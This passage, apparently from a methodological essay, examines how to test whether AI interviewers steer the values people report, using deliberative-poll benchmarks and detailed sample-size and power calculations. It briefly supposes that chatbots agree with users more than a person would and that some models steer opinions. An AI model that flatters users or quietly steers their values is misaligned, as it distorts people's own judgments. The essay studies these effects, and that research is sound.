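Even a well-measured, lasting change in the person may not be a distortion. The woman might say the interview helped her realise what she wanted. On this view, her answer on the form would have been the distorted one, because she would have given it without thinking.

The objection has merit because random assignment shows only that the interview caused the change. Judging whether the new answer is better requires separate evidence.

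One possible test is stability. If the interview clarified a participant's priorities, she should still hold them weeks later, and her answers should vary less between occasions than those of people who filled in the form. But distorted answers can also last, as the effect of Teng and colleagues' persuasive chatbot did. A shift that fades is also hard to interpret, because people can forget a good reason for changing their answers.

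Another test is whether interviews predict people's later choices. Geiecke and Jaravel cite work by Chopra and Haaland in which the content of AI interviews about the stock market predicted people's choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. This suggests people hadn't just said whatever came to mind. Su and colleagues, however, conclude that an interview of about an hour captures a person's traits but not how that person makes decisions.

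A correct prediction can also result from steering. If model A talks the woman into putting family first and she then turns down the promotion, the record will have predicted her choice because the interview helped cause it. Researchers could instead test how well each arm's answers match what people did before the study, such as how they spent their free evenings last month. An interview can't change how people spent those evenings, but a demanding boss may have influenced that more than the woman's values did.

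Researchers can also tell people how the interview might have influenced them and ask whether they stand by their answers. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) used a similar procedure. Participants led an interview in which a second interviewer asked follow-up questions. They judged those questions, learned that GPT-4o had written them, and then reflected on them again. A study of values would need a more specific disclosure, for example that people interviewed by model A rated family 0.20 points higher than people who answered scripted questions.

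If the woman keeps her answer after hearing this, that is some evidence that the interview clarified her values, because steering that depends on going unnoticed should weaken once she knows about it. But she may keep her answer out of consistency, or drop it because she dislikes the idea that a machine influenced her. The people who answered the script should therefore get an equivalent disclosure about its influence. If 15% of them revise their answers and 16% of the interviewed people do, the revisions provide little evidence about the interview.

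### Deliberative polls as a standard

All these tests rely on the person's own later answers or behaviour. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose an outside standard, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers questions about policies, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. The idea is that people can accept this process as fair even if they disagree about which way opinions should move. If a model moves opinions in the same direction as the poll does, that is some evidence that its influence is benign.

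The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the design of AI chatbots from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 US adults, who each rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10 and talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Each person had a 75% chance of discussing the policies they had rated and a 25% chance of talking about travel. In the policy conversations, the models' only instruction was to keep their name and maker secret.

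Half of the topics concerned chatbots, and using one might itself change what people think about how companies should design them. The travel conversation controlled for this because people who talked about travel also used a chatbot. The researchers told the models to keep to travel so that participants couldn't bring up the proposals they had just rated.

Policy conversations averaged ten minutes, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Ignoring direction, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. The researchers then compared each proposal's average change with its change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, on both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The researchers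 found no evidence of such a match in the travel group (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the match comes from discussing the issue with a model, and that neither using a chatbot nor thinking about the issue on one's own can explain it. The travel group is better evidence against the chatbot explanation than against the reflection explanation because, like the chats about pets in Teng and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't show what reflection alone would have done. The travel group was also only about a third as large as the discussion group, which makes a match harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be stronger evidence.

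The conversations also affected disagreement differently than deliberation did. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after people talked to a model, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant on its own, but its difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers suggest that models may agree with users more than a citizen with opposing views would, but they didn't test this. Average opinion can therefore move as it does in a deliberative poll while individuals move further apart, much as they did with the agreeable model.

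Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections to their own standard. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The approach comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are from the United States. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model could also give people better information than a poll did and move them in the opposite direction, and the benchmark would then penalize the model for an improvement. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

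A match could also have less reassuring causes. Briefing materials may have the same slant as the texts that models learn from. The models may also have learned from published accounts of these polls, since all four took place before the models came out.

The standard is also limited for value interviews because a deliberative poll shows only how average opinion on a public question changes when people become better informed. Its participants can't work out how much weight a particular woman should give her career. Her answer could move toward career while the average moves toward family, and still be clearer than her earlier answer.

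Comparing models is a more modest test that needs no outside standard. In the invented example, people average 4.30 after model A and 4.12 after the third model. Random assignment gives both models the same mix of people, so the averages should be about equal if both interviews uncovered priorities that people already had. Because the averages differ, at least one interview must be doing something else. If people form their priorities during the interview, either result could be legitimate, but then the company that picks the model helps decide what people value, and people should know that before they agree to the interview.

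## How many participants does a small effect require?

Two interview arms will have slightly different averages even if both models affect people in the same way, because each arm contains different people. A study needs enough participants to distinguish a real difference from this chance difference. For effects as small as those in most experiments so far, that usually means hundreds or thousands of people per arm.

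### The formula for two arms

If each arm has $n$ people whose answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of each arm has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Dividing the second standard error by $\sigma$ gives $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is on the same scale as the standardised effect $d$.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no true difference. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would land above the threshold and half below. To land above it 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So

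$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| True effect (d) | Where it moves someone from the middle of the group | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69th percentile | 63 |
| 0.2 | 58th percentile | 393 |
| 0.1 | 54th percentile | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 52nd percentile | 6,280 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, the average effect of being asked in the 2020 review of health behaviour, a study would need about 4,360 people per arm. Raising that chance to 90% takes about a third more people at any effect size.

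### Which difference to plan for

A researcher who wants to know what the model adds to ordinary questions needs enough participants to detect the difference between the model interview and the script. Because the script has an effect too, this difference is usually smaller than the one between the model interview and no conversation, which is usually the largest in a study.

The table applies the formula to the invented averages on the scale from career (1) to family (7), with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between people.

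| Comparison | Difference in points | d | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A and no dialogue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 393 |
| Model A and the script | 0.20 | 0.13 | 883 |
| Model B and the script | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2,453 |
| Model A and model B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 5,519 |

With 393 people per arm, a study would detect model A's difference from the baseline 80% of the time, but would miss its difference from the script slightly more than half the time. A study that detected the first and missed the second would report that the interview changes the values people report, but that it found no difference between the interview and the script. Readers could easily conclude that the model doesn't steer people.

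### What a pretest saves

People's final answers differ mainly because they differed before the study began. If the pretest and final answers correlate at $r$, the pretest predicts a share $r^2$ of the variance in the final answers. A regression that includes the pretest removes that share, so the study needs only $1 - r^2$ times as many participants.

| d | No pretest | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
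|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 294 | 200 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,177 | 801 | 298 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 4,710 | 3,200 | 1,190 |

Subtracting each person's first answer from their last works less well. The factor is then $2(1 - r)$, which equals 1 at a correlation of 0.5, so the pretest doesn't reduce the number of participants needed. Below 0.5, subtraction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the pretest. At 0.9, the two methods are almost equally good.

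The correlation depends on the questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues split the PVQ-RR into three parallel forms so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. When 100 people in a pre-study completed all three without AI, the forms correlated at 0.79 on average. In the main experiment, where people read a different dilemma before each form, the published detection limit implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 for personal focus.

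In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, participants' first and final answers to the single question about feminism had a correlation of 0.94. A researcher who planned with that figure would recruit too few people, because conversation with the model moved some participants much more than others, which made their final answers harder to predict from their first ones. Judging by the spread of individual changes in the two arms, comparing the non-directive conversation with the control group required nearly twice as many people as a correlation of 0.94 in both arms would suggest.

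### Does a pretest shrink the effect?

These smaller sample sizes assume that the pretest doesn't change the effect of the interview, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared survey experiments with and without repeated measurement in six studies. Both designs tended to give the same results, but repeated measurement made them considerably more precise. The researchers encouraged others to use repeated measurement, and many did.

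*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested the claim on 13,163 US adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six short experiments. Two of the six, chosen at random for each person, measured the outcome once, and the other four measured it twice. In one experiment, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. Among people from the Prolific panel, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a pretest, and by 0.068 with one.

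The estimated effect was smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Nine of the 18 come from the three experiments, out of six, that put treated and untreated people in separate groups, as an interview study would. All nine effects shrank, by between 10% and 56% and by about a quarter on average. Only three of the nine reductions were statistically significant on their own, but all nine effects would rarely change in the same direction by chance.

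Jordan and colleagues still recommend a pretest for most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the study, similarly recommends repeated measurement, but for "many" applications rather than most.

That recommendation concerns how close an estimate comes to the truth. The chance of detecting an effect at all suffers more. If the pretest shrinks the effect by a share $s$, the formula becomes

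$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,(1 - r^2)}{d^2(1 - s)^2}$$

If the pretest shrinks the effect by a quarter, detecting an effect that would otherwise be 0.1 takes about 1,420 people per arm at a pretest-posttest correlation of 0.7, instead of 801. That is only slightly fewer than the 1,570 needed without a pretest. At a correlation of 0.9, the study needs 530 per arm, which is still far fewer. Below a correlation of about 0.66, the pretest would reduce power overall.

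Whether a pretest improves accuracy also depends on the size of the study. If the true effect is 0.1, the correlation is 0.7 and the pretest shrinks the effect by a quarter, the typical total error with 800 people per arm is about 0.044 with the pretest and 0.050 without it. With 5,000 people per arm, the error is 0.029 with the pretest and 0.020 without it. More participants reduce chance error but not bias, so a very large study is more accurate without the pretest.

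Nobody knows whether the effect of a ten-minute interview would also shrink by a quarter. The experiments by Jordan and colleagues used short texts and wording changes, and people who have talked with a model about their weekends may feel less bound by their earlier rating. A cautious researcher would still plan for some shrinkage.

Parallel forms should help, because people can't repeat an answer to a portrait they haven't seen. But in the pre-study by Rahman and colleagues, the average score for openness to change or self-enhancement differed by up to 0.37 points between forms, which is as large as the shifts in the main experiment. The researchers therefore varied the order of the forms and adjusted for them in the analysis. Another option is to ask related questions beforehand, such as how people spent their free evenings last month, so that they have no earlier rating to stick to. If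 the answers correlate with the final ones at 0.5, the study still needs a quarter fewer participants.

### Interviewing each person twice

Researchers could need even fewer participants if models A and B interviewed the same people in random order, with a final questionnaire after each interview. Each person's two answers have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 470 people in total, compared with about 1,600 across two separate arms with an equally predictive pretest.

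The weakness is carryover, the first interview's lingering effect during the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) states that combining both orders gives the true average effect only if average carryover is the same in both. Suppose model A's interview still moves people's answers 0.06 toward family when model B interviews them, while model B's interview moves their later answers to model A only 0.02 in the same direction.

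| Order | After model A | After model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A first | 4.30 | 4.28 | 0.02 |
| Model B first | 4.32 | 4.22 | 0.10 |

The average difference is 0.06, although the true difference is 0.08. If both interviews had carried over by 0.04, the average would have been right. Unequal carryover is quite likely here, because a model that steers people more strongly will probably also have a larger carryover effect. Checking for it means comparing people who did the interviews in different orders, which requires the large samples the design was supposed to avoid.

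### Planning from a gap that someone has observed

With 50 people per arm, Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect a gap of 0.372 points between two models, but the widest they observed was 0.145, one task after the conversation. The number of participants grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a true gap of that size would take

$$50 \times \left(\frac{0.372}{0.145}\right)^2 \approx 329 \text{ people per arm}$$

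The widest gap right after the conversation was 0.117 points, which would take about 505.

Neither figure is a good basis for a new study, because the observed gaps may be due to chance. Even if all three models had identical effects, the highest and lowest of the three averages would typically differ by about 0.16 points in a study of this size, which is more than either observed gap. A researcher who recruited 329 people per arm could be looking for a difference that doesn't exist, or could miss a real one of 0.08.

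It is better to base the sample size on the smallest gap that would change a decision than on the gaps earlier studies observed. If a company would switch models over a gap of 0.1 points in personal focus but not over a smaller one, it needs about 690 people per arm.

Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the true effect, because these studies reach significance mostly when chance has inflated the estimate. With 50 people per arm, no pretest and a true effect of 0.2, an estimate has to reach 0.39 to be significant, which is nearly double the true effect. Someone who planned the next study around 0.39 would recruit about 100 people per arm and have only a 30% chance of detecting the true effect.

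Both experiments with published power calculations assumed larger effects than those that matter for steering. Rahman and colleagues planned for a "medium" difference across their four arms. If all three models had the same effect, a difference of that size would put each model arm about 0.58 standard deviations from the readers. The calculation did not account for small differences between models.

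*The AI's Poker Face* planned for 277 people in four arms, assuming an effect equivalent to about $d = 0.4$ between two equal groups. The non-directive conversation had a smaller effect, about $d = 0.14$. The paper reports more than 99% power with its final 616 participants, but that figure applies to the assumed effect. If the true shift equaled the 0.37 points the researchers found, they had about a 75% chance of detecting it. With the planned 277 people, the chance would have been about 40%, so the extra recruitment may well have made the finding possible.

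### More arms and more tests

When several models are compared with the same script arm, making that arm larger improves every comparison, because each of its participants counts in all of them. With $k$ models and a fixed total number of participants, the comparisons are most precise when the script arm has $\sqrt{k}$ times as many people as each model arm.

The $\sqrt{3}$ rule makes comparisons with the script only modestly more precise. With 4,000 people split equally among three models and a script, each arm has 1,000. The rule instead assigns 1,464 to the script and 845 to each model, which reduces the standard error of each comparison with the script by about 3% but increases the standard error between two models by about 9%. Researchers who care about both kinds of comparison might choose an allocation between the two.

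More comparisons also produce more false positives. If three independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 14%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% threshold for each test by the number of tests. For three tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.39 standard errors, and keeping 80% power requires a third more participants. Six arms have fifteen possible pairs, and correcting for all of them requires about 80% more participants than making no correction.

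The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Rahman and colleagues used it for their three comparisons with the readers. The published figures imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.0013, 0.004 and 0.02, which the correction multiplies by three, two and one to give 0.004, 0.008 and 0.02.

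A researcher who names one main comparison before the study doesn't have to adjust its significance threshold for the other comparisons. It makes sense to choose the comparison the study was designed to make, such as model A against the script.

### Interactions need far more people

The crossed designs in earlier examples varied two things at once, such as adaptive questions and evaluative comments. With $N$ participants, the main effect of comments compares the half who received them with the half who didn't, and its standard error is $2/\sqrt{N}$. The interaction compares two such differences, each based on half the participants, so its standard error is $4/\sqrt{N}$.

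Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. Interactions are often smaller, and one half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many people. Detecting a main effect of 0.2 takes about 785 people in total, so detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes about 12,560.

The invented interaction between comments and adaptive questions was 0.06 points, or 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 78,500 people. A pretest that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome would reduce this to about 40,000, if taking the pretest didn't shrink the effect. A study of realistic size can estimate the main effects and rule out very large interactions, but the lack of a significant interaction wouldn't show that the two features work independently.

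### Twenty interviewers with fifty interviews each

People who had the same human interviewer have something in common, so their answers carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If each interviewer conducts $m$ interviews and a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between interviewers, the loss is the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Suppose 20 interviewers conduct 50 interviews each and $\rho$ is 0.02. The design effect is 1.98, so the 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 505 independent ones.

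| Interviewers | Interviews each | Total interviews | Equivalent independent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 505 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 671 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 847 |

However many interviews 20 interviewers conduct, the results are no more precise than those from 1,000 independent interviews. Hiring more interviewers helps much more than having each one conduct more interviews.

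In the invented example, model A's average was 0.15 points higher than the trained survey interviewers' average, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting this difference takes about 1,570 interviews by the model and about 3,100 by humans, spread over 62 interviewers.

A pretest doesn't solve this problem, because it predicts differences between participants but not between the interviewers they later meet. For the 20 interviewers with 50 interviews each, a pretest with a correlation of 0.7 removes about a quarter of the chance variation in the average, rather than the half it would remove if the interviews were independent.

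### Three models, however many people

The same limit applies when researchers use a few models to draw conclusions about language models in general. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true effects across models, in the same standardised units as $d$. If $k$ models interview $n$ people each, the average effect across models has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{1}{kn}}$$

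Adding participants shrinks only the second term. With three models and a spread of 0.1, the standard error can't fall below $0.1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.058. The table shows results for the same 3,000 interviews divided among different numbers of models, and does not include the extra uncertainty from the script arm.

| Models | People per model | Standard error | Lowest possible standard error | 95% interval |
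|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.058 | ±0.26 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.037 | 0.032 | ±0.08 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.018 | ±0.05 |

The interval for three models is so wide because researchers also have to estimate the spread from only three values. The interval therefore has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

In the invented example, the three models' average shift beyond the script was 0.11 points. That figure is almost exact for those three models, but as an estimate for models in general, its interval runs from −0.11 to 0.34, so the average model might even move people toward career.

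This analysis treats the models as a random sample, so models that share much of their training material add less information than the table indicates. A study with three models can avoid this problem by limiting its claim to those three.

### Showing that two interviewers are alike

Showing that two models are alike requires an equivalence test, which combines two tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, one test must show that the difference is below 0.1 and the other that it is above −0.1. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

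Each of the two tests uses a threshold of 1.645 standard errors. Both have to succeed, so for an overall success rate of 80% each may fail only 10% of the time, which adds 1.28. If the true difference is zero and the margin is $\Delta$,

$$n = \frac{2(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{17.1}{\Delta^2}$$

For a margin of 0.1, this gives about 1,713 people per arm, or about 874 with a pretest that correlates at 0.7. If the models truly differ by 0.05, halfway to the margin, the test needs about 4,950 people per arm without a pretest.

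Rahman and colleagues would have needed about 1,080 people per arm to show that the effects of two of their models differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, assuming the true effects were equal.

An equivalence test can rule out only differences larger than its margin. In their pre-study, the same researchers tested whether the three forms of the questionnaire were equivalent within 0.5 scale points, and all 24 tests showed equivalence with only 100 people. But the conversations in the main experiment shifted personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, so two forms could pass as equivalent while differing by more than the effect under study. Balancing the order of the forms protected the experiment from such differences, which the equivalence tests alone would not have done.

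### Dividing 4,000 participants

Suppose a team has 4,000 people and mainly wants to know whether model A changes their answers more than a script does. It also wants to compare model A with two other models and to measure the script's own effect. Everyone takes a pretest that correlates with the final answers at 0.7 and completes the final questionnaire. The team assigns 1,200 people to the script, 1,000 to model A, and 600 each to the other two models and the no-dialogue baseline. The script gets the most people because most of the comparisons use it.

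The table gives the smallest difference each comparison would detect 80% of the time, and its chance of detecting the difference in the invented example. These figures assume no correction for multiple tests and no shrinkage from the pretest.

| Comparison | Invented difference (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) | Chance of detecting the invented difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A and the script | 0.20 | 0.13 | 99% |
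| Model A and no dialogue | 0.30 | 0.15 | over 99% |
| Average of the three models and the script | 0.11 | 0.11 | 83% |
| Model B and the script | 0.12 | 0.15 | 61% |
| The script and no dialogue | 0.10 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Model A and model B | 0.08 | 0.15 | 30% |
| The third model and the script | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7% |

The study has enough participants to answer its main question even if the pretest shrinks every effect by a quarter. The chance of detecting the difference between model A and the script would still be about 90%. But the same shrinkage would reduce the chance of detecting a difference between the script and the average of the three models from 83% to about 59%. If the team corrects the six secondary comparisons for multiple tests, the smallest detectable effects in those comparisons grow by up to a quarter.

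A study of 4,000 people could not reliably distinguish model A from model B, however it allocated them. Even with everyone in those two arms, it would detect the 0.08-point difference only 66% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 5,630 people. If the two models had the same effect, the planned arms could at best show that their effects were within about 0.16 points of each other.

The team also can't find out whether the pretest changed the effect of the interview, because every participant takes the pretest. Leaving it out for half of them wouldn't help much. Detecting the hypothetical 0.12-point interaction between the pretest and the interview would take nearly 20,000 people without adjustment for starting answers.

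The 4,000 are people who answer the final questionnaire, so the team has to recruit more. *The AI's Poker Face* lost 29% of the people who had passed its first attention check. At that rate, the team would have to start with about 5,650.
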